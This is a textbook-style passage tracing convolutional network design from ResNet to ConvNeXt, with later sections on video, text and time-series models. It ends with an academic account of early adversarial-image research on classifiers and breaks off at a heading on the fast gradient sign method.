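Batch normalisation made plain networks with dozens of layers trainable, but they performed worse than shallower ones. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained two networks on ImageNet that differed only in depth. The top-1 validation error was 27.94% with 18 layers and 28.54% with 34.

The 34-layer network also had a higher training error than the 18-layer one throughout training. Overfitting does not explain this, because an overfitted network does well on its training images. The larger network should have been able to do at least as well as the smaller one, since 18 of its layers could be copied from the trained smaller network and the other 16 could pass their input through unchanged, giving identical answers. Gradient descent failed to find that solution, and training three times as long did not help. Kaiming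 He and colleagues also checked that the gradients had not vanished on their way back through the layers.

Their remedy was to add each block's input to its output:

y = x + F(x)

In the equation y = F(x) + x, F stands for two or three convolutional layers with batch normalisation, and x reaches the sum by a shortcut, also known as the identity path. The layers therefore have to learn only the difference between the desired output and the input. If a block isn't useful, driving its weights towards zero brings F(x) close to zero and y close to x. Without the shortcut, several layers with ReLUs between them would have to learn to reproduce their input exactly, which is difficult.

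The shortcut also helps the backward pass. For a single number x, the derivative of y is 1 + F′(x). Even when F′(x) is tiny, the 1 carries the error signal back to the earlier layers at full strength. But the measured gradients in the plain network were healthy, so vanishing gradients can't fully explain its failure at 34 layers.

With shortcuts, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%. The shortcuts in this comparison add no parameters, so size can't account for the gain. At 18 layers they barely changed the final error (27.88% with shortcuts, 27.94% without), which fits the idea that they solve a problem specific to deep networks. Kaiming He and colleagues also found that the outputs of individual layers were generally smaller with shortcuts, as one would expect if most blocks make small corrections.

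The deepest ImageNet version, ResNet-152, has 152 layers but needs only 11.3 billion multiply-adds per image, against 19.6 billion for the 19-layer VGG. Like Inception, it saves computation by applying larger kernels to fewer channels. A block reduces 256 channels to 64 with 1 × 1 kernels, applies 3 × 3 kernels to those, and expands the result to 256 again. An ensemble of six ResNets won the 2015 contest with an error of 3.57%.

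| Network | Layers with weights | Top-5 error, one network | Top-5 error, ensemble |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AlexNet (2012) | 8 | 18.2% | 15.3% |
| VGG (2014) | 19 | 7.0% | 6.8% |
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 22 | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| GoogLeNet variant with batch normalisation (2015) | 31 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| ResNet-152 (2015) | 152 | 4.5% | 3.6% |

Some of the single-network figures were measured on validation images and others on test images, and most come from averaging predictions over many crops of each image. With one network and one crop, GoogLeNet's error was 10.1%. VGG's ensemble figure was obtained after the contest.

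Even with shortcut connections, adding layers can increase test error. On CIFAR-10, Kaiming He and colleagues reached a test error of 6.43% with 110 layers but 7.93% with 1,202, although the larger network's training error was below 0.1%. The cause was probably overfitting.

### Wider networks and cheaper convolutions

In 2016 Sergey Zagoruyko and Nikos Komodakis asked whether ResNets needed so many layers. The ResNets used on CIFAR-10 had only 16, 32 and 64 channels in their three stages, and WideResNet multiplied these widths by a factor k. A layer's weight count is proportional to its input channels times its output channels, so this multiplies the number of weights by about k². WRN-28-10, with 28 layers and k = 10, has 160, 320 and 640 channels and 36.5 million parameters. Its error on CIFAR-10 was about 4%, compared with 4.6% for a ResNet of 1,001 layers. A few wide layers also run faster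 on a GPU than hundreds of thin ones, because layers must be computed one after another.

WideResNets became the usual networks for robustness research, which relies heavily on CIFAR-10. So many papers use WRN-28-10 or the slightly deeper WRN-34-10 that researchers can compare defences on the same architecture.

Phones need the opposite kind of design. An ordinary convolution does two jobs at once, combining neighbouring pixels and combining channels. A depthwise separable convolution does them one after the other. The depthwise step gives each input channel its own k × k kernel, and the pointwise step mixes the channels with 1 × 1 kernels. For 3 × 3 kernels with 256 channels in and out, the weights are:

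- ordinary convolution: 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 = 589,824
- depthwise separable: 3 × 3 × 256 + 256 × 256 = 2,304 + 65,536 = 67,840

That is 8.7 times fewer, and the number of multiplications falls by the same factor. In general, both counts fall to 1/C_out + 1/k² of the original, where C_out is the number of output channels. Nearly all of what remains is channel mixing, so a larger depthwise kernel adds very little to either count.

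Andrew Howard and colleagues at Google built MobileNet (2017) from depthwise separable convolutions. It classified 70.6% of ImageNet images correctly with 4.2 million parameters. The same network with ordinary convolutions reached 71.7% but needed 29.3 million parameters and more than eight times the computation.

### Why a small shift can change the answer

Most of these networks shrink their feature maps with strided layers, which keep one value and skip the next. The sampling theorem from signal processing implies that keeping every second value preserves only patterns that repeat no faster than every four pixels. Finer patterns come out as different, coarser ones, an effect known as aliasing. For example, the signal 0 1 0 1 0 1 sampled at every second position gives 0 0 0, but the same signal shifted by one pixel gives 1 1 1.

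A ResNet reduces a 224 × 224 image to 7 × 7 feature maps, a factor of 32 in each direction. Ignoring border effects, these maps are guaranteed to shift with the image only when it moves by a multiple of 32 pixels both horizontally and vertically, which is true of one in 1,024 whole-pixel shifts. For other shifts, translation equivariance depends on whether the feature maps are smooth.

Convolutional networks often change their classification of an image when it shifts slightly. Aharon Azulay and Yair Weiss (2018) shrank photographs, placed them inside a larger frame and moved them a pixel at a time. A shift too small for a viewer to notice could take the probability of the correct class from nearly 1 to nearly 0. The newer and deeper networks in their tests, including ResNet-50, were less stable than VGG. Random crops during training should teach a network to ignore position, but they helped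 mainly on pictures framed like those in the training set, ImageNet, whose photographers tend to put the object in the middle.

The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur before sampling. Richard Zhang (2019) worked out how to combine this with max pooling. His method takes the maximum at every position, applies a small blur, and only then reduces the resolution. The toy signal from Kainz's lecture shows the difference. Ordinary pooling turned 0 0 1 1 0 0 into 0 1 0, which adds up to 1, and its shifted copy into 0 1 1, which adds up to 2. With blur weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ and zeros beyond the ends, Zhang's method gives 0.25 1 0.25 and 0 0.75 0.75. These outputs still differ, but both add up to 1.5, so a network that averages its last feature maps would get the same value for both positions.

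On ImageNet, Zhang measured how often a network assigned the same class to two differently shifted crops of one photograph. Blurring raised this rate for ResNet-50 from about 89% to about 91% and improved accuracy by roughly one point. The blur therefore helps, but most of the instability remains, partly because the ReLUs after each blurred layer create new sharp edges. Anadi Chaman and Ivan Dokmanić (2021) went further and made the sampling grid depend on where the values are largest, so that the grid moves with the image. This gives perfect consistency for shifts in which pixels that leave one side re-enter on the other. The guarantee doesn't cover real camera movements, which bring in new pixels at the border.

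### Vision transformers and ConvNeXt

In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google applied the transformer, a design from language processing, to images almost unchanged. Their vision transformer cuts a 224 × 224 pixel image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and turns each into a list of numbers, or vector. Instead of sliding kernels over the image, each layer uses self-attention, which compares every patch with every other, converts the scores into weights with softmax, and gives each patch a weighted average of information from all of them. A patch can therefore use information from anywhere in the image, even in the first layer. The attention weights also depend on the image, while a kernel's weights are the same for every input.

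The transformer has no built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together or that a pattern means the same thing everywhere in an image, so it has to learn this from data. The first vision transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size when trained on ImageNet alone. After training on 300 million images from Google's internal collection, the largest reached 88.6% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 87.5% for the best ResNet trained on the same collection, and it used about a quarter of the computation.

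The transformers' advantage over convolutional networks may have come partly from their newer training methods. To separate the effects of architecture and training, Zhuang Liu and colleagues (2022) started from ResNet-50 and changed one thing at a time, borrowing from the Swin transformer, a popular variant that restricts attention to local windows. They called the result ConvNeXt.

| Change, in order | ImageNet top-1 accuracy |
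|---|---:|
| ResNet-50, original training | 76.1% |
| Modern training methods | 78.8% |
| More blocks in the third stage | 79.4% |
| First layer cuts the image into 4 × 4 patches | 79.5% |
| Depthwise convolutions and more channels | 80.5% |
| Blocks that widen in the middle instead of narrowing | 80.6% |
| 7 × 7 depthwise kernels | 80.6% |
| Fewer activation functions, and a smoother one than ReLU | 81.3% |
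| Fewer normalisation layers, no longer dependent on the batch | 81.5% |
| Separate layers for reducing resolution | 82.0% |

ConvNeXt, which uses no attention, exceeded the 81.3% accuracy of the Swin transformer with about the same amount of computation. The largest single gain, 2.7 points out of 5.9, came from longer training, stronger distortion of the training images and a better optimiser, before any changes to the architecture. Ross Wightman and colleagues had already shown in 2021 that an unmodified ResNet-50 could reach 80.4% with improved training. Much of the apparent superiority of early transformers came from comparing them with convolutional networks trained using older methods.

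The table records one sequence of steps between the two designs, and another sequence would divide the gains differently. Depthwise convolutions by themselves lowered accuracy to 78.3%, and it rose to 80.5% only with the extra channels that their compute savings allowed.

Transformers might still have pulled ahead with more data. Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2023 with convolutional networks trained on about four billion labelled images. Their best network reached 90.4% accuracy on ImageNet, about the same as vision transformers with comparable computing budgets. The choice between the two designs seems to affect accuracy on ordinary images much less than the data and training do, though this may not hold for adversarial images.

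### Where convolution is still the choice

Researchers kept moving to transformers even though convolutional networks were equally accurate. One practical reason is that a transformer handles image patches and words in the same way, which makes it easier to combine with a language model. Researchers who train general-purpose image models on unlabelled data now also mostly use transformers.

Meta's DINOv3 (Siméoni and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the resulting division of labour between transformers and convolutional networks. Its main model is a vision transformer with seven billion parameters. Meta trained smaller networks to imitate it, including four ConvNeXts with 29 to 198 million parameters for devices with limited resources. Much of the hardware in such devices is optimised for convolution, and engineers have more experience running convolutional networks with low-precision numbers.

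Convolution also needs less additional computation than full self-attention as image resolution increases. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples the computation in a convolutional layer, but multiplies the comparisons in full self-attention by 16, because there are four times as many patches and each is compared with all the others. Many designers therefore combine the two. Apple's FastVLM (Vasu and colleagues, 2025), which answers questions about images, uses convolutional stages to shrink the image by a factor of 32 in each direction before applying attention.

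Medical imaging is the clearest case in which transformers have not displaced convolutional networks. Wald and colleagues (2025), who were trying to build a better transformer for outlining organs and tumours in three-dimensional scans, acknowledged that convolutional networks still dominated the main benchmarks. They also found that removing the transformer part of some published hybrid networks made no difference to performance. Their own transformer, Primus, was competitive with the best convolutional networks but did not clearly surpass them. Collections of labelled scans are often small, which gives convolutional networks an advantage because they don't have to learn translation equivariance from the data.

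Convolutional networks have a less secure lead in real-time object detection. The YOLO family of detectors, which find and label objects in video as it arrives, stayed convolutional for years because attention was too slow. Tian, Ye and Doermann (2025) built YOLOv12 around a form of attention that needs less computation because it works within separate areas of the image. Their smallest model scored 1.2 points higher on a standard detection benchmark than its mainly convolutional predecessor at a similar speed, though it also has many convolutional layers.

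## Convolution for video, text and time series, 2014–2026

An image network slides its kernels along two axes, height and width. Video adds a third, time, while a sentence or a sensor recording has only one ordered axis. The arithmetic of convolution is the same in every case, but the designs differ because video needs far more computation, words must first be converted to numbers, and the relevant evidence in a long signal may lie thousands of steps earlier.

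### Video

A colour clip has four axes: frame, height, width and colour channel. Early video networks often took 16 frames of 112 × 112 pixels, which contain 602,112 numbers, four times as many as a 224 × 224 colour photograph. The simplest way to classify a clip is to run an image network on single frames and average its predictions. Carreira and Zisserman (2017) point out in *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?* that this ignores the order of the frames, so the network may be unable to tell opening a door from closing it.

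Another option is to stack the frames as extra input channels. Tran, Bourdev and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks*, explain why this helps little. The kernel still slides only along height and width and sums its products over all the frames at once. The first feature map therefore has no time axis, and later layers can't follow a movement any further.

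Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Two-Stream Convolutional Networks for Action Recognition in Videos*, avoided the problem by computing the motion beforehand and supplying it as input. They trained two image networks and combined their scores. One network classified a single frame. The other received optical flow, which records how far each pixel moves horizontally and vertically between frames. A conventional algorithm computed the flow, and the network took ten consecutive flow fields as 20 input channels, one horizontal and one vertical per field. Because a moving camera shifts the whole picture, they subtracted the average movement from each field.

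They tested the design on UCF-101, about 13,000 clips of 101 human actions. The frame network classified 73.0% of the test clips correctly, the flow network 83.7%, and the two together 88.0%, about the same as the best hand-designed features. The networks made different mistakes. The frame network confused hammering with head massage, perhaps because both show a face, while the flow network confused it with brushing teeth, where a hand also moves up and down.

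*SMART-Vision* (2025), a survey of action recognition, calls the two-stream design a turning point because earlier networks did not represent space and time explicitly. In a comparison of networks trained from random weights, accuracy was 52.3% with single frames, 56.4% with a stack of 11 raw frames, and 81.0% with optical flow. With only 9,500 training clips, the network evidently couldn't learn to extract motion from raw frames by itself.

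A 3D kernel slides along time as well as height and width. Each output covers a few neighbouring frames and the feature map keeps its time axis, so deeper layers can combine short movements into longer ones. The extra axis makes the kernels larger. For a layer with 64 input channels and 128 output channels, the weights are:

- 2D kernels: 3 × 3 × 64 × 128 = 73,728
- 3D kernels: 3 × 3 × 3 × 64 × 128 = 221,184

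Tran, Bourdev and colleagues tested how many frames a kernel should span and found that three worked better than one, five or seven. Most of the weights were in the fully connected layers, so the total differed by less than 0.3% between networks, too little to explain the result. The team then built C3D, which has eight layers of 3 × 3 × 3 kernels, and trained it on 1.1 million sports videos. Its features gave 82.3% accuracy on UCF-101, and features from three networks gave 85.2%, still below the two-stream result.

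C3D's advantage was its speed of 313 frames per second, compared with 1.2 for the optical flow algorithm on a GPU. The comparison probably understates the speed of optical flow, because Tran and colleagues included the time for reading and writing files. Simonyan and Zisserman had excluded that time and reported 0.06 seconds per pair of frames, or about 17 pairs per second.

C3D also had to learn everything from video, because ImageNet networks have two-dimensional kernels. Carreira and Zisserman reused those kernels in a network they called I3D. They repeated each 2D kernel N times along the time axis and divided every weight by N. With N = 3, the edge detector from the first section, with −1 0 1 in each row, becomes three copies with −⅓ 0 ⅓ in each row. On a clip that shows the same picture three times, each copy contributes a third of the original response, so the total is again 3. Before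 it is trained on video, I3D therefore responds to a motionless clip exactly as the image network responds to a single frame. Training can then make the copies differ, so that the kernel responds to change between frames.

Carreira and Zisserman compared five designs on Kinetics, a collection with 240,000 training clips of 400 actions. The C3D-like network classified 56.1% of the test clips correctly. An image network followed by a recurrent network, which reads the frames in order and updates a running summary, reached 63.3%. The two-stream network reached 65.6%, and a version that merged its streams with a 3D layer reached 67.2%. I3D with two streams reached 74.2%. The C3D-like network was at a disadvantage because it started from random weights and trained on shorter clips at half the resolution. I3D reached 71.1% without optical flow, so even a network with 3D kernels benefited from flow.

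Tran, Wang and colleagues (2017) compared the kernels more fairly in *A Closer Look at Spatiotemporal Convolutions for Action Recognition*. They trained 18-layer ResNets from random weights on the same 16-frame Kinetics clips, changing only the type of convolution.

| Kernels | Parameters | Accuracy on Kinetics |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2D, frames stacked as channels | 11.4 million | 58.9% |
| 2D, each frame separately | 11.4 million | 60.5% |
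| 3D in the early layers, 2D in the rest | 11.7 million | 64.7% |
| 3D in every layer | 33.4 million | 64.2% |
| 3D split into space and time, R(2+1)D | 33.3 million | 68.0% |

The mixed network matches the full 3D network with about a third of the parameters, so the gain over 2D does not come from size. The best network, R(2+1)D, replaces each 3D convolution with a 2D convolution over height and width, a ReLU, and a 1D convolution over time. To keep the number of weights the same, Tran and colleagues choose the number of 2D kernels M by the formula

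M = ⌊t d² N_in N_out / (d² N_in + t N_out)⌋

where t is the kernel's length in frames, d its width in pixels, and N_in and N_out the numbers of channels. For the layer with 221,184 weights, M = ⌊221,184 / 960⌋ = 230. The spatial step then has 230 × 9 × 64 = 132,480 weights and the temporal step 230 × 3 × 128 = 88,320, for a total of 220,800. The split network also had a lower training error than the 3D one, which suggests that it is easier to train and not merely better at generalising.

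Processing frames separately gave 60.5%, so modelling motion added less than 8 points. Many actions in Kinetics are recognisable from a single picture of, for example, a swimming pool or a violin.

*SlowFast Networks for Video Recognition* (Feichtenhofer, Fan and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that runs two convolutional networks side by side at different frame rates, based on the idea that objects change identity more slowly than they move. The slow pathway takes four frames from a 64-frame clip, and the fast pathway takes 32. The fast pathway has an eighth as many channels, so it uses only about 20% of the computation, and it passes its features to the slow pathway at several depths. On Kinetics, the slow pathway alone reached 72.6% accuracy and the fast pathway alone 51.7%, but together they reached 75.6%. Removing colour from the fast pathway's input lowered accuracy by only 0.1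 points, which would be expected if that pathway mainly detects movement.

The largest SlowFast network reached 79.8% accuracy on the Kinetics validation clips without optical flow or ImageNet training, compared with 75.7% for two-stream I3D. About one point came from added blocks that compare distant positions, a form of attention. The network also required a lot of computation, because Feichtenhofer and colleagues averaged its predictions over 30 views of each video, at 234 billion multiply-adds per view, or about 7 trillion in total.

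Transformers have since overtaken convolutional networks in video classification. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (Assran and colleagues, 2025) was trained on over a million hours of unlabelled video, and a small classifier on top of its fixed features reached 87.3% on Kinetics. Much of that lead probably comes from the training data. The transformer first cuts the video into blocks of 2 frames by 16 × 16 pixels, which amounts to a 3D convolution whose stride equals its kernel size. Convolution plays a larger role in video generation. Alibaba's Wan (2025) uses a 3D convolutional network to compress a clip by a factor of 4 in time and 8 in each spatial direction, and a transformer then works on the compressed version.

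### Text

A sentence has one ordered axis, the sequence of words. Because words are symbols, networks represent them with word embeddings, vectors of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. Numbering the words alphabetically would instead put "good" next to "goods" and far from "excellent". Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, used vectors of 300 numbers that another program had already learned from 100 billion words of Google News. A sentence of n words becomes a table with n rows and 300 columns. The order of the columns has no meaning, so a kernel spans all of them, as it does the colour channels of an image, and slides only from word to word.

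Kim's classifier has a single convolutional layer. For example, its input might be "the film was not very good", with each word represented by only two numbers for simplicity. "Good" is (1, 0), "not" is (0, 1) and every other word is (0, 0). A filter two words wide has weights (0, 1) for the first word and (1, 0) for the second, with a bias of −1. It would output 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for the phrase "not good", and at most 0 if either word appeared without the other. Two wider filters have the same weights at their ends and zeros between them.

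| Filter width | Pattern it detects | Feature map after ReLU | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 2 words | not, good | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 |
| 3 words | not, any word, good | 0 0 0 1 | 1 |
| 4 words | not, any two words, good | 0 0 0 | 0 |

A filter of width h fits in n − h + 1 places in a sentence of n words, so the three feature maps of this six-word sentence have five, four and three values. Only the three-word filter matches its pattern, at "not very good". Max-over-time pooling then keeps the largest value of each map, which gives the list 0, 1, 0. The list has the same length for any sentence, so a fully connected layer and softmax can turn it into class probabilities. Pooling discards position and count, so the list indicates that "not very good" occurred, but not whether it came before or after "excellent", or how many times it occurred.

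Zhang and Wallace (2015) also illustrate filters of two, three and four words in *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks*. Kim used widths of three, four and five, with 100 filters of each. These filters have 300 × (3 + 4 + 5) × 100 = 360,000 weights, while the vectors for the 18,765 different words in his collection of film reviews contain about 5.6 million numbers, so most of the classifier's parameters are in the embeddings. With random initial vectors, the model correctly classified 76.1% of the film reviews as positive or negative. With the Google vectors left unchanged it reached 81.0%, and adjusting them during training raised this to 81.5%. The model improved on the best published results in four of seven tasks.

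Adjusting word vectors during training can correct a weakness of embeddings. In the original vectors, the closest word to "bad" was "good", because the two occur in the same kinds of sentences. After training on a film review task, the closest word was "terrible".

Zhang and Wallace repeated the film review experiment many times with the same settings, and the average accuracy varied from 80.7% to 81.6%. A half-point difference from a single run, like some of those in Kim's results, is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another. When they used filters of only one width, a width of seven words worked best, at 81.7%, but filters one word wide still reached 77.9%. With max-over-time pooling, one-word filters can't detect word order, so most reviews must contain individual words that indicate whether the review is positive or negative.

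Word vectors cannot help with a misspelling that never occurred in training. In *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (2015), Xiang Zhang, Junbo Zhao and Yann LeCun treated text as a raw sequence of characters. They encoded each of 70 characters as a list of 69 zeros and a 1, and gave the network 1,014 characters at a time. Its first kernels spanned seven characters, about the length of a word. Six convolutional layers and three rounds of pooling shrank the 1,014 positions to 34. The network beat simple word-counting methods only when it had millions of training texts. With a few hundred thousand, counting words and short phrases usually worked as well or better, presumably because the network had to learn from scratch which strings of letters form words.

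Researchers then tried to repeat the success of deep image networks with text. Conneau, Schwenk and colleagues (2016), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, found that character-level networks improved with depth up to 29 convolutional layers. But Johnson and Zhang (2016), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Categorization*, obtained lower error rates on the same eight datasets with a shallow word-level network, which had more parameters but ran much faster. The two groups had prepared the texts differently, so the comparison is not exact. *Evolving Character-level Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (2020) still described the effect of depth on text classifiers as poorly understood.

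Translation requires more than detecting a phrase, because the output depends on how distant words relate. In 2016 most translation systems were recurrent and processed words one after another. A convolutional layer can process all the words in a source sentence at once, and a stack of these layers connects distant words in fewer steps. Gehring, Auli and colleagues calculate in *A Convolutional Encoder Model for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) that kernels of width k need (n − 1)/(k − 1) layers, rounded up, to connect all n words, while a recurrent network takes n steps. With kernels of width 3, a 25-word sentence needs 12 layers instead of 25 steps.

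That system still produced its translation with a recurrent network. Gehring (2017), in *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning*, and four colleagues replaced this part too. *Curb Your Carbon Emissions* (2021) gives the formula for the new state of word i in each layer:

h_i(new) = v(W [h_{i−k/2}, …, h_{i+k/2}] + b) + h_i

W is the kernel, v is a gate in which half of the outputs control how much of the other half passes through, and the last term is a residual connection. The network adds a position embedding to each word vector because a kernel alone does not encode a word's position in the sentence. In the decoder, which generates the translation, the kernels cover only the words already produced. Every decoder layer also has an attention mechanism, which finds the relevant words in the source sentence.

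One month later, *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer, which still used attention but no convolution. On a standard English–German test, it scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 25.2 for the convolutional network. A smaller transformer scored 27.3 with about a third of the convolutional network's training computation. As in the vision transformer, attention connects all positions in one layer, with weights that depend on the input, so it can link a pronoun to its noun wherever the noun appears.

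The input-dependent weights seem to matter more than the long reach. In 2019 Felix Wu and colleagues let each word determine the weights of its own kernel, and their network scored 29.7 on the same test, slightly better than the best transformer at the time. But by then researchers were training transformers on huge amounts of unlabelled text. Yi Tay and colleagues (2021) trained convolutional networks the same way and found them competitive at classifying single texts, but much worse at tasks that require comparing two texts, such as finding the answer to a question in a passage.

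Purely convolutional language models are now rare, but short convolutions have returned as a low-compute supplement to attention. In the first three models of Liquid AI's LFM2 (2025), a family designed for phones and laptops, ten of the 16 blocks process neighbouring words with gated convolutions, whose kernels are only three tokens (words or pieces of words) long. The other six use attention to handle distant words.

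### Time series

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as a heart trace or the hourly demand for electricity. Kernels slide along the time axis, and when several sensors record together, each one is a channel. The time-delay network of the 1980s already worked this way, but on only 15 time steps of speech. Raw audio has 16,000 or more samples per second, so a network needs a much larger receptive field. A forecasting network must also not use values from the future.

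A causal convolution meets the second requirement because its kernel covers only step t and earlier steps, whereas an ordinary kernel centred on t also covers later ones. To make a convolution with a kernel of length k causal, the designer places all the padding, k − 1 zeros, before the series. With the kernel (½, ½), the series 3, 5, 4, 7 becomes 1.5, 4, 4.5, 5.5. Changing the final 7 to 9 changes only the last output.

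Dilated convolution enlarges the receptive field by leaving gaps between the values that the kernel covers. With dilation d, the output at step t is

y_t = w_0 x_t + w_1 x_{t−d} + … + w_{k−1} x_{t−(k−1)d}

The kernel still has k weights but reaches back (k − 1)d steps, so each layer adds (k − 1)d steps to the receptive field. If the dilation doubles from layer to layer, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2^(L−1), the dilations add up to 2^L − 1. The receptive field of L layers is therefore

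1 + (k − 1)(2^L − 1)

For k = 2 and ten layers, this gives 1 + 1,023 = 1,024 steps. Without dilation, ten layers would cover 11 steps, and covering 1,024 would take 1,023 layers. The dilated network still covers every step in its range despite the gaps, because each layer either stays at the same step or jumps back by its dilation. Every distance from 0 to 1,023 is the sum of exactly one set of these jumps, just as every number has one binary form.

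Aäron van den Oord and colleagues at DeepMind built WaveNet (2016) from such layers. It generates speech one sample at a time, using softmax to choose among 256 possible values. At 16,000 samples per second, 1,024 steps are only 64 milliseconds, so WaveNet repeats the sequence of ten dilations several times. Three repetitions cover 1 + 3 × 1,023 = 3,070 steps, or about 0.19 seconds. Listeners rated its American English at 4.21 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 3.86 for the best earlier system and 4.55 for recorded human speech. The network could process all the samples in parallel during training because the recording already existed, but generation was slow because each new sample could be computed only after the previous one.

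WaveNet suggested that convolution could replace recurrent networks for sequences in general. Shaojie Bai, Zico Kolter and Vladlen Koltun tested this in 2018 with a simple temporal convolutional network (TCN), made of causal, dilated convolutions with residual connections. They compared it with the two most common recurrent designs, the LSTM and the GRU, at similar model sizes.

| Task | Measure | LSTM | GRU | TCN |
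|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST digits, one pixel at a time | accuracy | 87.2% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| The same, pixels in a fixed random order | accuracy | 85.7% | 87.3% | 97.2% |
| Recalling ten symbols after 1,000 steps | loss | 0.0204 | 0.0197 | 0.000035 |
| Predicting the next notes in folk tunes | loss | 3.29 | 3.46 | 3.07 |
| Predicting the next word in a small newspaper collection | perplexity | 78.9 | 92.5 | 88.7 |

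Lower is better for loss and for perplexity, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next word. The recall task shows the largest difference. A recurrent network can in principle retain information indefinitely, but in practice each step may overwrite part of its running summary. The TCN has direct access to any old values inside its receptive field.

The LSTM performed best on the newspaper text, and Bai and colleagues acknowledged that more specialised recurrent networks did better than the plain ones they tested on some of these tasks. A TCN also has a drawback on live data, because it has to store all the past values in its receptive field, while a recurrent network stores only a summary of past inputs.

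A network that classifies a whole series has the complete recording, so its kernels need not be causal, as they must be when predicting the next value, but labelled examples are often scarce. The usual test is the UCR archive, whose datasets range from heartbeats to leaf outlines. Hassan Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2019) trained nine kinds of neural network ten times each on 97 datasets, 85 of them from this archive, for a total of 8,730 models. A ResNet with one-dimensional kernels was the most accurate on 50 of the 85 UCR datasets. They found no significant difference between it and HIVE-COTE, a large ensemble of mostly conventional classifiers that was then the most accurate method.

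Much of the group's next network, InceptionTime, comes from GoogLeNet. Each module applies kernels of 10, 20 and 40 steps in parallel, and six modules give a receptive field of 1 + 6 × 39 = 235 steps. On a small collection, accuracy can vary considerably with the random starting weights, so InceptionTime averages five networks. It beat HIVE-COTE on 40 collections, lost on 39 and tied on six. Its main advantage was speed, since HIVE-COTE needed more than eight days for one set of 1,500 short series, while InceptionTime could train on the same number of series in an hour.

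Angus Dempster, François Petitjean and Geoffrey Webb then showed that the kernels need no training. Their method, ROCKET (2019), generates 10,000 kernels with random weights, lengths of 7, 9 or 11, and random dilations. It slides each kernel along the series and records the largest output, as in Kim's text classifier, and the proportion of positive outputs. The maximum indicates whether a pattern occurs, and the proportion indicates how much of the series matches it. A simple linear classifier then learns from the resulting 20,000 numbers. ROCKET was about as accurate as the best existing methods, and training and testing it on all 85 collections took under two hours. Recording the proportion contributed more to its accuracy than any other design choice.

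MiniRocket (2021), by Dempster, Daniel Schmidt and Webb, replaces ROCKET's random kernels with a fixed set of 84 whose weights take only two values. It is about as accurate as ROCKET and up to 75 times faster on large datasets. The exact weights evidently matter little when the linear classifier receives features from enough combinations of kernel, dilation and bias. In a 2024 comparison, Matthew Middlehurst, Patrick Schäfer and Anthony Bagnall found that the two most accurate classifiers were a descendant of ROCKET and a new version of HIVE-COTE, which includes an ensemble of ROCKET classifiers.

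The archive may favour such methods. Dempster and colleagues (2025) note that its collections have a median size of only 217 examples, which rewards models that are hard to overfit. They released MONSTER, a set of much larger collections, to test whether the ranking changes when there is enough data to learn good kernels. In forecasting, developers of large pretrained models have moved away from convolution. Amazon's Chronos-2 (2025), which can forecast a new series without further training, is a transformer that cuts the series into short patches, as a vision transformer does with an image.

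## The discovery of adversarial images, 2013–2017

Researchers used gradients to fool simpler classifiers before they tried it on deep image networks. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked software that detects malicious PDF files. They started from a malicious file and changed it step by step in the direction that lowered the classifier's score fastest. They only added content, because removing something could break the file. The detectors, which included support vector machines and small neural networks, were easy to evade.

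*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), by some of the same researchers, explains that earlier evasion methods worked on linear classifiers, or on classifiers that give one of the two classes a region without dents or holes. The new method, following the gradient, also works when the boundary between the classes curves in complicated ways, as in a neural network.

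### Searching for the smallest change

A malicious PDF only has to keep working, whereas an adversarial image also has to look the same to a person. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, began from the natural expectation that a network which classifies new photographs well will give nearly identical photographs the same label. To test this, they took an image x with m pixel values between 0 and 1, picked a wrong class l, and looked for the smallest change r that produces it:

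minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to C(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

The first condition is awkward because a class label jumps from one value to another and has no useful derivative. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with the loss for the target class:

minimise c·|r| + L(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

They solved this with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that uses successive gradients to estimate how the function curves. The constant c sets how heavily changes to the image are penalised. When c is near zero, the size of the change has almost no effect on the result, and when c is very large, the image stays the same. They tried different values to find the closest image that the network put in class l. Because c multiplies the size term, that image comes from the largest c that works, although they describe the search as looking for the smallest.

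"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) reported attacks on AlexNet, several small networks trained on MNIST, and a network with about a billion parameters trained on unlabelled YouTube images. The attacks produced a very close adversarial example for every image tried on every network. AlexNet classified altered versions of a varied set of photographs as ostriches, with an average distortion of 0.0065 over 64 examples. In the MNIST experiments, distortion means the root-mean-square change per pixel value. If the AlexNet figure uses the same measure, the typical change was under two of the 255 brightness steps.

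Szegedy and colleagues made their detailed measurements on the MNIST networks, none of which was convolutional. Adversarial changes with an average distortion of 0.058 reduced the accuracy of a network with two hidden layers from 100% to zero on its own training images. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors in that network. With a standard deviation of 1, the digits were hardly readable, yet a similar network still classified 51% of them correctly. The direction of the change therefore matters much more than its size. Many of the adversarial images also fooled networks that the researchers had trained separately.

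They then calculated an upper bound on how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change in its input. The bound was 2.75 for the first convolutional layer and between 3 and 11 for each of the other seven layers. Multiplied together, the eight bounds give about 790,000, without counting the normalisation layers. Such a loose bound doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist, though a small one would have ruled them out.

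### The fast gradient sign method

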